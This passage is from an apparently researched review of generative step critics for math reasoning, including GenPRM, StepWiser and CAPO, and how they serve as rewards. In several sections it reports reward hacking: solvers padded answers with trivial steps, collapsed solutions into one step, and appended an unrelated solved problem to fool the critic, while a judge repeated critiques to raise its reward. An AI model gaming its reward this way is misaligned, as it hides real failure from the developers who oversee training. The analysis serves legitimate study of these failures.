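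| First step | Correct? | Chance after | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use 2^100 instead | yes | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Multiply up to 7^100 by hand | yes | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Use 3^100 instead | no | 0.85 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Restate the problem | yes | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 |

A rule that accepts any step with at least one successful continuation would accept all four. The ratio rejects the long multiplication but still accepts the false step about 3^100, because it measures progress rather than correctness.

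The threshold is below 1 because the estimates are noisy. Suppose a step leaves the true chance at 0.5, and each estimate uses 64 continuations. The ratio will fall below 1 nearly half the time by luck, but below 0.8 only about one time in ten. With a threshold of 0.8, the 7-billion-parameter critic scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, against 72.3 with a threshold of 1 and 73.2 with the at-least-one-success rule. The main results use the same benchmark, so some of the two-point gain over the at-least-one-success rule may come from tuning the threshold to it.

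Next, QwQ-32B wrote an analysis of each step and a Python script to check it. A program ran the script and appended the output, and QwQ-32B continued from there, sometimes correcting its analysis. At the end it named the first wrong step or reported that there was none. If its verdict on any step conflicted with the ratio label, Zhao and colleagues discarded the whole solution.

This filter removed about 51 percent of the candidates and left 23,000 examples. A competent judge would accept the long multiplication in the table above and reject the step about 3^100, so the filter would remove both solutions. The remaining data should therefore contain few cases where correctness and progress differ, which gives the critic little training in distinguishing them.

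The trained critic follows the same routine for each step. It writes a critique and a script, receives the script's output, and gives a verdict. The score is the probability of "Yes", as in GenRM.

GenPRM produces a separate number for each step, unlike ThinkPRM. The following are its ProcessBench scores and those of several critics that write no reasoning.

| Critic | Parameters | Training examples | One pass | Average of eight critiques |
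|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | 1.5 billion | 23,000 | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM | 7 billion | 23,000 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM | 32 billion | 23,000 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| GenPRM's data, verdicts only | 7 billion | 23,000 | 60.0 | – |
| Critic trained on PRM800K | 7 billion | 264,000 | 56.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | about 344,000 | 73.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | about 344,000 | 78.3 | – |

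In the fourth row, the most informative control, using the same labels without written reasoning lowers the score by 15 points. Most of the benefit comes from the prose rather than the code. With eight critiques, a version trained on written analysis alone scored 78.8, compared with 69.6 for code alone and 80.5 for the full version.

A single GenPRM critique scores only 1.7 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a discriminative critic of the same size, and uses about 345 tokens per step on MATH problems. On Omni-MATH, GenPRM located 63.5 percent of the errors, compared with 55.2 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but it also wrongly faulted more of the correct solutions, 22.6 percent compared with 17.0 percent. QwQ-32B, which generated GenPRM's training texts, scores 83.7 on ProcessBench, higher than any version of GenPRM.

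In best-of-N selection with up to 256 solutions, GenPRM beat the discriminative critics on four mathematics benchmarks. In the published version of *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also counted the tokens used on one set of competition problems. They found that with a small token budget, sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than using GenPRM. GenPRM was better only with a large budget.

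Zhao and colleagues gave two solvers GenPRM's critiques and asked them to revise their answers, though they did not test guided search. After three rounds, the solvers' average accuracy rose from 45.7 to 51.5 percent. It reached 47.2 percent with critiques from an untuned reasoning model of the same size, and 46.1 percent with the solvers' own critiques. A solver that reads a critique can use its explanation of an error, which is lost when the critique is reduced to a step reward.

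### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Both filters compare verdicts and ignore the reasons given for them. One of GenPRM's published transcripts shows how a verdict can be right when the reason for it is wrong. The solution being checked replaces cos 86° with sin 2°, but cos x equals sin(90° − x), so the replacement should be sin 4°. GenPRM first approves the step, writing that 86 is 90 − 2. It then runs code that shows the values differ, and judges the step wrong because of "the trigonometric identity used here". But the identity is valid, and the mistake is in the subtraction. GenPRM calculates that 90 − 86 is 4 only later. If it had stopped before then, its verdict would have been the same, and a filter on verdicts would have kept the faulty explanation.

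Sound solutions are an even weaker test of the reasons. A verification that consisted of "this looks right" after every step of a sound solution would pass ThinkPRM's filter without checking anything, and 92.3 percent of the step labels in ThinkPRM's training set are "correct". Flawed solutions are a stronger test, since a verification must accept every step before the error and reject the step that contains it.

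Khalifa and colleagues also tried a looser filter that checked only whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. It kept 128,000 texts, compared with 65,000 for the step-by-step filter, but the critic trained on them was substantially worse. They acknowledge in a footnote that "spurious chains may still exist" even with the stricter filter.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem directly in a different task, in which a judge picks the better of two responses. It compared judges' critiques with human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26 percent of the cases where it picked the right response, and a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge did so in 44 percent. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may have been valid but different from the human's. A judge can often guess correctly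 when there are only two possible verdicts, and this is also true when it judges a single step.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved a judge's reasons by training it with a reward that required both the right verdict and reasons that matched a human's. The judge's agreement with human reasons was 37 percent, compared with 25 percent when they rewarded only verdicts. ThinkPRM and GenPRM include no comparable check.

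A step reward is still correct if the critic reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. But the critic may be relying on a cue that happens to accompany errors in its training data, and that cue may stop accompanying errors once the solver's writing changes.

### From choosing answers to training a solver

In best-of-N selection, the critic scores solutions from a fixed solver. Suppose one solution in 1,000 is wrong but gets a perfect score from the critic. A batch of 32 will contain at least one such solution about 3 percent of the time, and choosing it does not make the solver more likely to write another.

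Even rare mistakes by the critic matter in training. If it wrongly accepts about one solution in 1,000, an update on 64 problems with 16 rollouts each would include about one such solution. If the critic correctly rejects the other 15 rollouts for that problem, GRPO gives the accepted one an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. The flaw then becomes more common in later batches, where it earns more rewards. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that trained solvers could earn rewards above 0.9 from several discriminative critics while getting fewer than 4 percent of answers right.

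Even without such a failure, a good critic may add little. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several step critics as rewards, using the same solver, data and training budget. With one critic trained on step labels, the solver's average accuracy was 59.0 percent, slightly below the 59.2 percent it scored before reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, it reached 63.3 percent, but only the paper's own method substantially beat ordinary GRPO.

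No one appears to have published a reinforcement learning run that used ThinkPRM or GenPRM itself as the reward. The closest test is *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), which used a similar recipe. Its labels came from a 32-billion-parameter model rather than from humans or known answers. The model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote settled the verdict on each step. One verification that matched the majority on every step became a training example. Rahman and colleagues used these examples to train two 14-billion-parameter critics, one that writes reasons before its verdicts and one that lists only verdicts.

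The critic that writes reasons scored slightly lower on ProcessBench, with 65.7 against 67.5, but did better as a reward. Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen solver with GRPO and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (solver before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Known final answers | 43.9% |
| Critic, verdicts only | 44.1% |
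| Critic, reasons and verdicts | 47.4% |

This is the most direct evidence that written reasoning can improve a reward. Surprisingly, a fallible critic worked better than checking against known answers, perhaps because it rejected solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. But the margins are uncertain. The average includes two 30-problem AIME competitions, and on each the lead over the verdict-only critic is one problem. The lead on three benchmarks is 7.1 points in the paper's training curves, but only 3.1 when calculated from its final results.

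Also, the reward in that table was the critic's final yes or no on the whole solution, applied equally to every token, rather than a step reward. Rahman and colleagues tried several ways to add the step verdicts. The best one computed the advantage from the final verdict but applied it only to steps whose own verdict matched the final one, so sound steps in failed solutions received no penalty. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 41.1 to 44.0 percent.

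Other versions gave the solver something to exploit. One reward combined the final verdict y, which is 1 or 0, with the share of steps that the critic marked correct:

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y$$

where k of the n steps are correct. In the coat problem, three of five steps are correct and the answer is wrong, so the reward is 0.24. If the solver splits step 2 into five trivial steps, seven of nine are correct and the reward rises to 0.31, with both errors still in place. Solvers learned to pad their solutions in this way. Under a different formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, they put the entire solution into a single step.

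Solvers could also exploit the final verdict. Before Rahman and colleagues restricted the output format, solvers learned to append an unrelated problem they had already solved. The critic judged that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero.

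## StepWiser: a step judge trained by reinforcement learning

ThinkPRM and GenPRM learned to check solutions by imitating verifications that a larger model wrote. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead had the critic write its own analyses and rewarded the critic when its verdict on a step matched a label.

The method has three stages. First, the solver learns to mark the steps in its own solutions. Each step then gets a label based on sampled continuations. Finally, the critic learns through GRPO to write an analysis of each step and then predict its label. Xiong and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, starting the solver and the critic from the same model in each case.

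### Teaching the solver to mark its own steps

Many systems split a solution at blank lines, which can leave pieces with nothing to judge. In one example from the paper, a piece contains only "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", and the equation is in the next piece.

Xiong and colleagues wrote rules for dividing solutions into better steps, which they call chunks. A chunk should serve one purpose, follow one continuous line of reasoning, and end when the solution enters a new phase, such as checking an answer after solving for it. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems, kept up to four correct ones per problem, and prompted Llama-3.1-70B to put tags around the chunks. They discarded any output that altered the original text, then fine-tuned the solver on the rest so it would write the tags itself.

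The average number of steps per solution fell from 9.9 to 6.8 for the 7-billion-parameter solver and from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller one. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed at 73.3 percent for the larger solver and rose from 44.2 to 44.7 percent for the smaller.

Training on chunks also improved critics, but only those trained by reinforcement learning. At 1.5 billion parameters, it raised their ProcessBench scores from 32.4 to 36.1 with one labelling rule and from 31.0 to 36.2 with another. Discriminative critics trained by ordinary fine-tuning scored about the same with or without chunks. The drawback is that each chunk gets a single label, even if it sets up an equation correctly and then multiplies wrongly.

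Xiong and colleagues expect chunking to help most with long-reasoning models, which they did not test. Splitting these models' solutions at blank lines produces more than 150 pieces of about 30 tokens each.

### Three rules for labelling a chunk

For the labels, Xiong and colleagues chose 40,000 problems on which the solver sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. After each chunk they sampled 16 continuations and recorded the share that reached the right answer, a job that took two weeks on eight GPUs for the larger model. Write v̂_i for that share after chunk i. They compared three ways of turning it into a good or bad label:

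$$\text{Abs-Q: good if } \hat{v}_i > 0$$

$$\text{Rel-Ratio: good if } \hat{v}_i / \hat{v}_{i-1} > \gamma$$

$$\text{Rel-Effective: good if } \hat{v}_i + \alpha \left[ b(\hat{v}_i) - b(\hat{v}_{i-1}) \right] > 0, \qquad b(v) = 1 - (1 - v)^4$$

Abs-Q is the rule from Math-Shepherd, which accepts a chunk if at least one continuation succeeds. Rel-Ratio is nearly the same as GenPRM's rule and accepts a chunk if it preserved most of the solver's chance of success. Rel-Effective adapts a formula from Setlur and colleagues, adding the current chance of success to a measure of progress. In the formula, b(v) is the chance that at least one of four continuations succeeds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Xiong and colleagues set γ to 0.7 and α to 0.8.

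Suppose a chunk takes the success rate from 0.8 to 0.3. Abs-Q calls it good, because 0.3 is above zero. Rel-Ratio calls it bad, because 0.3 / 0.8 is 0.375. For Rel-Effective, b falls from 0.998 to 0.760, so the total is

$$0.3 + 0.8 \times (0.760 - 0.998) \approx +0.11$$

and the chunk is good. The table applies the three rules to this and some other changes.

| Success rate before and after | Abs-Q | Rel-Ratio | Rel-Effective |
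|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.50 | good | good (5.00) | good (+0.97) |
| 0.60 → 0.55 | good | good (0.92) | good (+0.54) |
| 0.80 → 0.30 | good | bad (0.38) | good (+0.11) |
| 0.80 → 0.20 | good | bad (0.25) | bad (−0.13) |
| 0.80 → 0 | bad | bad (0) | bad (−0.80) |

Xiong and colleagues use the first two rows to criticize Abs-Q for not distinguishing a large improvement from a slight decline. But with the settings they chose, the other two rules don't distinguish them either.

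Rel-Effective is lenient because it passes any chunk whose score is above zero. Setlur and colleagues used the score itself, so a step scoring +0.11 would rank below most alternatives, but the cutoff discards that comparison. The score is the chance of success plus a progress term. Since the chance of success is never negative, a harmful chunk still passes unless its negative progress term outweighs that chance.

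### How noisy the labels are

With 16 continuations, the standard error of the estimated success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v(1 - v)}{16}},$$

which is 0.125 when the true rate v is 0.5. Consider a chunk that leaves the true rate at 0.5. By luck, 10 of 16 continuations might succeed before it and 7 of 16 after it. The ratio is then 0.7, and Rel-Ratio marks a harmless chunk as bad. An accident of this kind happens about 17 percent of the time. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is large enough for the rule to catch it almost always.

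Rel-Ratio also uses each estimate twice. If the solver succeeds by luck after chunk 3, chunk 3 looks better than it is and chunk 4 looks worse.

Abs-Q is least reliable for nearly hopeless positions. If the true chance of success is 0.05, at least one of 16 continuations will succeed 56 percent of the time, and the chunk will be labeled "good". *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives more generally that "good" labels based on few successes are the least reliable. These labels can't be told apart from the others, because 1 success in 16 and 16 in 16 both become "good". *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) proposes training critics on the success count itself, so that the number of continuations behind an estimate also matters.

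More continuations would reduce this noise, but as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out, the label would still depend on whether the solver recovers from a wrong step or fails after a correct one. Solvers probably recover more often as they get better at catching their own mistakes.

### Training the critic

The critic reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk. It writes an analysis and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". The reward is 1 if this verdict matches the label and 0 if not. GRPO compares the rewards of four analyses of the same chunk. If all four reach the same verdict, their rewards are equal and the critic learns nothing from them.

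In early runs, the critic's outputs lost their variety, especially at 7 billion parameters, and training stalled after about 200 updates. Xiong and colleagues raised GRPO's clipping limit to 28 percent for increases in a token's probability and kept it at 20 percent for decreases. This let unlikely wordings become more probable faster, and the critic kept exploring.

StepWiser also balanced the training data by removing good chunks at random until good and bad labels were equally common. Under Abs-Q, 70.2 percent of the smaller model's chunks had been labeled good, so a judge that approved every chunk would have received an average reward of 0.70. Balancing lowered this to 0.50.

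### Results on ProcessBench

The discriminative critics in the table learned from the same kinds of labels by ordinary fine-tuning and wrote no analysis. All have 7 billion parameters.

| Labelling rule | Discriminative critic | StepWiser | StepWiser, majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abs-Q | 38.9 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| Rel-Ratio | 35.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
| Rel-Effective | 39.7 | 61.9 | 64.1 |

With Rel-Effective, StepWiser scored 61.9 against the other critic's 39.7. The two critics differ in both written reasoning and training method, but these effects can be separated using a further run with Rel-Ratio. With that signal, a critic trained by reinforcement learning to give only a verdict scored 47.9, compared with 60.5 for StepWiser and 35.7 for the critic with neither reinforcement learning nor written reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for about 12 points of the 25-point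 gap, and written reasoning for the other 13.

The smaller model gained much less from written reasoning, scoring 36.2 with it and 34.3 without. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a stronger model benefits more because the written analysis draws on reasoning ability the model already has.

StepWiser also trained the smaller critic offline, on a fixed set of analyses with correct verdicts. That critic scored only 23.1, and the paper concludes that offline methods are not enough. GenPRM is a counterexample, since its model of the same size was also trained offline and scored 57.3. Good written examples from a stronger model may matter more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

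Xiong and colleagues report that the relative rules consistently beat Abs-Q, but their ProcessBench results are more mixed. For discriminative critics, Rel-Ratio was the worst rule at both sizes. For the smaller StepWiser critic, Rel-Effective scored 34.8, below Abs-Q's 36.1. The relative rules clearly beat Abs-Q only in the 7-billion-parameter StepWiser critics.

Zhang and colleagues, who built Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, found that one success in eight was the best cut-off for labelling a step as good and that stricter cut-offs made critics worse. This doesn't count against relative rules, because their cut-offs were absolute. If a hard problem has a success rate of 0.2 throughout, an absolute cut-off of 0.5 marks every sound step as bad, while a ratio rule marks them all as good.

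StepWiser scores 61.9, well below GenPRM (75.2) and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (73.5) at the same size. The StepWiser paper's comparison includes neither model. *GPRM* (2026) reports 74.3 for a 4-billion-parameter critic also trained with GRPO. That critic judges each step in light of the steps that follow it, while StepWiser is given only what came before. In a search, the solver would have to finish the solution before GPRM could judge a step. This would matter less in reinforcement learning, where the rollouts are already complete.

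Xiong and colleagues also argue that a critic learns more from step labels than from outcome labels. As evidence, they cite a score of 43.9 for TANGO, whose critic learns only from whether final answers are right, but TANGO and StepWiser differ in more than their labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite position. Its critic writes verdicts on both the steps and the final answer, but only the verdict on the answer affects the reward. The paper argues that a critic which follows the steps accurately will judge the answer better, so training favours accurate step verdicts without step labels.

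### Two failures with the same score

Removing written reasoning lowered the 7-billion-parameter Rel-Ratio critic's score from 60.5 to 47.9, and so did removing data balancing. The two altered critics failed in different ways, which shows in the two accuracies that the score combines (averaged here over the four problem sets).

| Critic | Errors located | Sound solutions passed | ProcessBench score |
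|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58.9% | 62.8% | 60.5 |
| No written reasoning | 39.8% | 61.8% | 47.9 |
| No balancing | 35.8% | 72.8% | 47.9 |

The critic trained without balanced data became lenient. It accepted ten points more of the correct solutions and located far fewer errors. When most labels are good, a critic gets more reward by approving when it is unsure, and GRPO reinforces this. If all four analyses of a bad chunk end in "Positive", all four get zero reward and training doesn't correct them. The leniency was greatest with Abs-Q labels, where the critic located only 28 percent of the errors. If this trend continued, the critic would collapse, giving nearly the same verdict whatever the solver wrote.

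Without written reasoning, the critic missed about a third of the errors that the full version found, and it didn't accept any more of the correct solutions. Almost all of the decline was on flawed solutions, although Xiong and colleagues describe it as a decline on both kinds. A plausible explanation is that finding an error often requires redoing the work, which a critic can't do if it has to answer immediately.

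A stricter cut-off might catch some of the errors that the lenient critic missed, since that critic has room to reject more solutions, unlike the critic without written reasoning.

### A prompt about errors and labels about progress

StepWiser prompts the critic to check whether the new chunk contains "any explicit errors" and to answer "Positive" if it is free of mistakes. The labels, however, measure whether the solver could still reach the right answer.

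In the earlier problem about the remainder of 7^100, a critic that follows its prompt should judge the long multiplication "Positive" and the false step about 3^100 "Negative". It gets no reward for the first judgment under either relative rule, since both label the multiplication bad, and none for the second under any of the three rules, since all of them label the false step good.

A critic trained on many such cases could learn to invent faults in valid but unhelpful work and to overlook harmless mistakes. Like the filters used for ThinkPRM and GenPRM, the reward does not depend on the reasons behind a verdict. In one published transcript, a chunk divides 6 by 3 to count the ways of splitting four balls into two pairs, and gets 2. The critic correctly calculates 3, but then praises the chunk for giving that answer. It still rejects the chunk because of a different error, so it would earn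 the full reward.

Xiong and colleagues do not report how often their labels conflict with whether a step is correct. Their critics' scores on ProcessBench, where people marked the errors, suggest that the labels are right often enough to be useful. Evidence from other systems suggests that conflicts are common. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if a 72-billion-parameter judge and the sampled continuations agreed on where the error was, which left only about 40 percent of the solutions. Some of the disagreements must have been the judge's mistakes, but a critic trained on the filtered data did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the labels from continuations.

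Zhao and colleagues state that a good step should be both correct and beneficial, and GenPRM's filter discards solutions on which the two tests disagree. StepWiser trains without such a filter, though Xiong and colleagues note that one could be added. Another option is to ask the judge explicitly about usefulness, as *SCOPE-RL* does, so that it can mark down a valid but unhelpful step without calling it false.

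### What the critic did for the solver

Xiong and colleagues used StepWiser to improve solutions in two ways. The first leaves the solver unchanged. StepWiser checks each chunk as the solver writes it, and the solver retries a rejected chunk up to five times. This raised the 7-billion-parameter solver's average accuracy on MATH500 and 1,000 held-out problems from 57.4 to 63.3 percent, compared with 61.5 percent with the best discriminative critic. StepWiser rejected more chunks, so some of its lead may come from the extra attempts.

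The second use does train the solver. For each problem, Xiong and colleagues sampled several solutions, kept those with the right answer, and chose the one whose chunks had the highest average score from the critic. They then fine-tuned the solver on the chosen solutions.

| How the training solutions were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.1% |
| Right final answer only | 60.9% |
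| Best discriminative critic | 61.9% |
| StepWiser, Rel-Effective | 63.0% |

StepWiser's 2.1-point lead over outcome-based choice amounts to 14 of the 500 MATH500 problems and 15 of the 1,000 other problems. Its lead over the best discriminative critic is 6 problems on MATH500 and 10 on the others.

This improves the solver at training time, as the paper says, but through data selection, not through step rewards in a policy-gradient update such as GRPO's. The critic only chooses among solutions that already have the right answer, so no step in a failed solution receives credit or blame. The solver also has no chance to adapt to the critic over repeated updates. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether StepWiser would stay reliable as a reward.

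Xiong and colleagues revised the paper on 27 August 2025, a day after its release. That version reports no policy-gradient training with StepWiser's verdicts as rewards, and no later study appears to have tried it. Such training is technically possible, since *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes earlier work that averages a trained critic's step scores over a solution and adds the average to the outcome reward in GRPO.

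A theoretical result from Setlur and colleagues suggests only modest gains. They showed that rewarding a solver for its own progress has the same average effect as rewarding outcomes alone. StepWiser's labels come from the solver's own continuations, so the result roughly applies, but not exactly, because StepWiser reduces progress to a binary verdict and Rel-Effective uses the success rate of the best of four attempts.

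Related experiments give mixed results:

- Setlur and colleagues kept their discriminative critics fixed during reinforcement learning, and the solvers continued to benefit after they had overtaken the model whose progress the critics predicted. When the reward was instead a strong model's chance of success, the solver learned only to rephrase the question.
- In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), one model writes both the solution and a verdict on each step. Adding those verdicts to the advantage raised accuracy on a single attempt by 1.2 percent and lowered the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 0.5 percent.
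- *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores each step against written criteria and reports large gains over other reinforcement learning methods on six benchmarks. It also measured the size of the credit assignment problem in a sample of 1,000 solutions: 18.2 percent of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9 percent of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

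*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen solver with step rewards computed directly from sampled continuations, without a critic. The solver learned more per update than with standard GRPO, but it finished 14.3 points lower when both methods could generate the same number of tokens, because the continuations used 91 percent of them. A critic like StepWiser would replace those continuations with one written analysis per chunk. But standard GRPO came within half a point of the same gain per update when its initial learning rate was doubled.

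## CAPO: an untrained language model as step critic

In Credit Assignment Policy Optimization (CAPO), Xie and colleagues prompt a general-purpose language model to find the wrong steps in each solution. They keep the model's weights fixed, so CAPO needs neither the step labels nor the critic training that StepWiser requires. They use the model's verdicts on steps directly in a GRPO-style update.

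In CAPO's experiments, the critic was a separate model, much larger than the solver. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged Qwen solvers of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged Llama solvers of 1 and 3 billion. Zhang nevertheless describes CAPO as a solver that criticises its own work, with no separate reward model. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) also uses a general model without further training to score AI agents' steps, but that model returns probabilities and writes no critique.

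### From a list of errors to a token reward

The critic reads a reference solution and the solver's whole solution, then lists the numbers of any wrong steps. Xie and colleagues usually combine four such lists by voting. Token t of solution i then receives the reward

$$R_t^i = C \, r_i - P \cdot \mathbb{1}[\, t \text{ is in a wrong step} \,]$$

where r_i is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not, C is the weight of the answer, and P is the penalty for a wrong step. The standard setting is C = 2 and P = 1. The table compares it with two others.

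| Final answer | Step | C = 2, P = 1 | C = 2, P = 2 | C = 2, P = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | sound | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| right | wrong | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| wrong | sound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | −1 | −2 | −5 |

With equal weights, a wrong step in a successful solution receives the same reward as a sound step in a failed one. With a penalty of 5, the wrong step receives less. Under the standard setting, every token in a successful solution receives more than any token in a failed one.

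The +1 case may be rare, because the critic is instructed to identify wrong steps only if it has judged the solution incorrect. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning receives no penalty if the critic accepts it because the answer is right.

CAPO computes each token's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of all tokens in the group from that token's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. In the solution to the coat problem, steps 3 and 4 of five are wrong. If the group contains this solution and three flawless ones, and all steps have the same length, ordinary GRPO would give every token of the failed solution an advantage of −1.73. CAPO gives −1.31 to its correct steps and −2.25 to the wrong ones. Here CAPO only reduces the penalty on correct steps, although Xie and colleagues write that their method keeps such steps from being unfairly penalized.

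If every solution in a group fails, the sound steps receive a positive advantage, because their reward of 0 is above the group's mean. CAPO can therefore learn from groups that give ordinary GRPO no signal.

### Results on four solvers

Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen solvers on 860,000 worked solutions. The Llama solvers started from instruction-tuned models. Reinforcement learning then used 7,500 or 9,800 mathematics problems, with 16 solutions per problem. They tested the solvers on mathematics competitions and problem sets, and on three multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge and science.

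| Solver | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO, answers checked by rule | CAPO, best voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 13.3 | 15.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | 24.3 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 31.3 | 31.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.7 | 34.5 | 37.0 |

For the two larger solvers, these averages don't match the paper's benchmark scores. The seven scores average 37.4 with CAPO and 35.4 with GRPO for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen solver, and 29.9 and 28.6 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama solver. CAPO's lead is then 2.0 points instead of 2.5 for Qwen, and 1.4 instead of 1.8 for Llama.

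The gains are also concentrated in a few tests. About half of the larger Qwen solver's gain comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 3.6 to 10.8 percent, which is about two more problems out of 30. That solver's average on the general benchmarks fell slightly. The larger Llama solver improved from 16.9 to 26.8 percent on AMC 2023, but its combined score on the other six benchmarks fell slightly.

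The last column reports whichever voting rule worked best for each solver, which favours CAPO. With a single critique and no voting, the larger Llama solver only matched its GRPO result of 28.6, and the smaller Qwen solver scored 31.1, just below its GRPO result.

### Other explanations for the gain

For both Qwen solvers, CAPO was compared with a GRPO baseline that did not improve on supervised fine-tuning. The low learning rate may be part of the reason. It was 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the 7-billion-parameter solver, a fiftieth of the rate in another study of solvers this size, discussed below. Xie and colleagues report that they trained all the models to convergence, but they don't give results for GRPO at a higher rate.

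Some of the gain may also come from knowledge transferred from the critic to the solver. Each critic had at least ten times as many parameters as its solver, and Xie and colleagues describe the relationship as "teacher-student". The solver learns from the critic's list of errors which of its calculations a model better at mathematics would reject. A critic of the solver's own size might provide much less of this benefit.

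In one CAPO experiment, the critic worked without the reference solution. The larger Qwen solver averaged 37.1 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 37.3 when the critic had the reference. The critic evidently didn't need the answer, but it could still use its own mathematical knowledge. The AIME result is also unstable. With the same voting rule and the reference solution, the solver scored 4.2 percent on AIME in this experiment and 7.1 percent in the main comparison.

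The other experiment added a generative critic's verdict on the whole solution to the rule-based reward. The larger Qwen solver's reported average was 34.5, the same as with GRPO alone. Such a verdict adds little when a program already checks the answer, so CAPO's benefit probably comes from knowing where the errors are. But a stronger model is also better at finding errors, so the result doesn't rule out knowledge transfer.

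Xie and colleagues also cite a 1.8-point rise in the smaller Qwen solver's average on the general benchmarks when the number of critiques per solution went from two to eight. Most of that rise came from GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, where accuracy went from 17.5 to 22.1 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The version with whole-solution verdicts improved almost as much on the general benchmarks, from 32.1 to 33.6, so the trend is weak evidence for step criticism in particular.

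### Padding with easy steps

Xie and colleagues varied the penalty on the smaller Qwen solver. The averages below are calculated from the paper's six benchmark scores, including the three general ones not shown.

| Step penalty, with C = 2 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 48.9 | 17.0 | 20.4 | 31.3 |
| 0.1 | 47.8 | 17.6 | 22.5 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 47.6 | 19.1 | 23.9 | 32.1 |
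| 2 | 51.1 | 17.5 | 19.9 | 31.2 |
| 5 | 46.8 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 29.6 |

A penalty of 1 gave the best average, but the differences are small until the penalty reaches 5. Equal weights gave the best MATH500 score despite the tie between two of the cases.

With a penalty of 5, the solver learned to write long runs of simple, correct steps. Its responses grew longer and its average reward per token rose, but fewer of its final answers were right.

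The normalisation helps to explain this. Suppose one solution in a group of four is flawless and the other three fail like the coat solution. With a penalty of 1, a sound step in a failed solution has an advantage of −0.18. With a penalty of 5, the wrong steps lower the group's mean so much that the same step has an advantage of +0.37. The solver then learns to write more such steps, even though they lead to wrong answers. Easy steps are safest because the critic rarely has grounds to reject them.

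Response length and reward per token also rose in the successful run on the larger Qwen solver. Xie and colleagues interpret this as better exploration, since accuracy rose too. Only accuracy distinguishes this run from the failed one, so a developer who watched the reward alone would have missed the failure.

Other researchers have seen similar padding. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists correct but irrelevant extra steps as a known form of reward hacking. Rahman and colleagues' solvers split simple operations into many steps, and the critic caught few of the errors in the resulting long solutions. Padding can therefore make a critic less accurate as well as dilute its penalties. Critics can also learn to pad. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for agreeing with human critiques, it began to repeat the same critique, and its process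 reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues that adjusting the weights only moves this kind of exploit elsewhere. It recommends rewarding good behaviour only when the final answer is right. In CAPO, this rule would limit step penalties to solutions with right answers, where the prompt makes the critic least likely to list errors.

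### SGPO: partial credit when every answer is wrong

When every answer in a group is wrong, a variant of GRPO called DAPO discards the group, as *NGRPO* (2025) describes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, use a step judge to rank the failures instead. The judge, an existing language model with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step. If k of n steps come before it, the solution's reward is

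$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta (k/n - \gamma))}$$

A right answer still earns 1. The paper gives the two constants as 10 and 0.5, and the formula makes most sense with β = 10 and γ = 0.5. The coat solution goes wrong at the third of five steps, so k/n is 0.4 and the reward is 0.27. A five-step solution that goes wrong at the first step earns 0.007, and one that goes wrong at the last earns 0.95.

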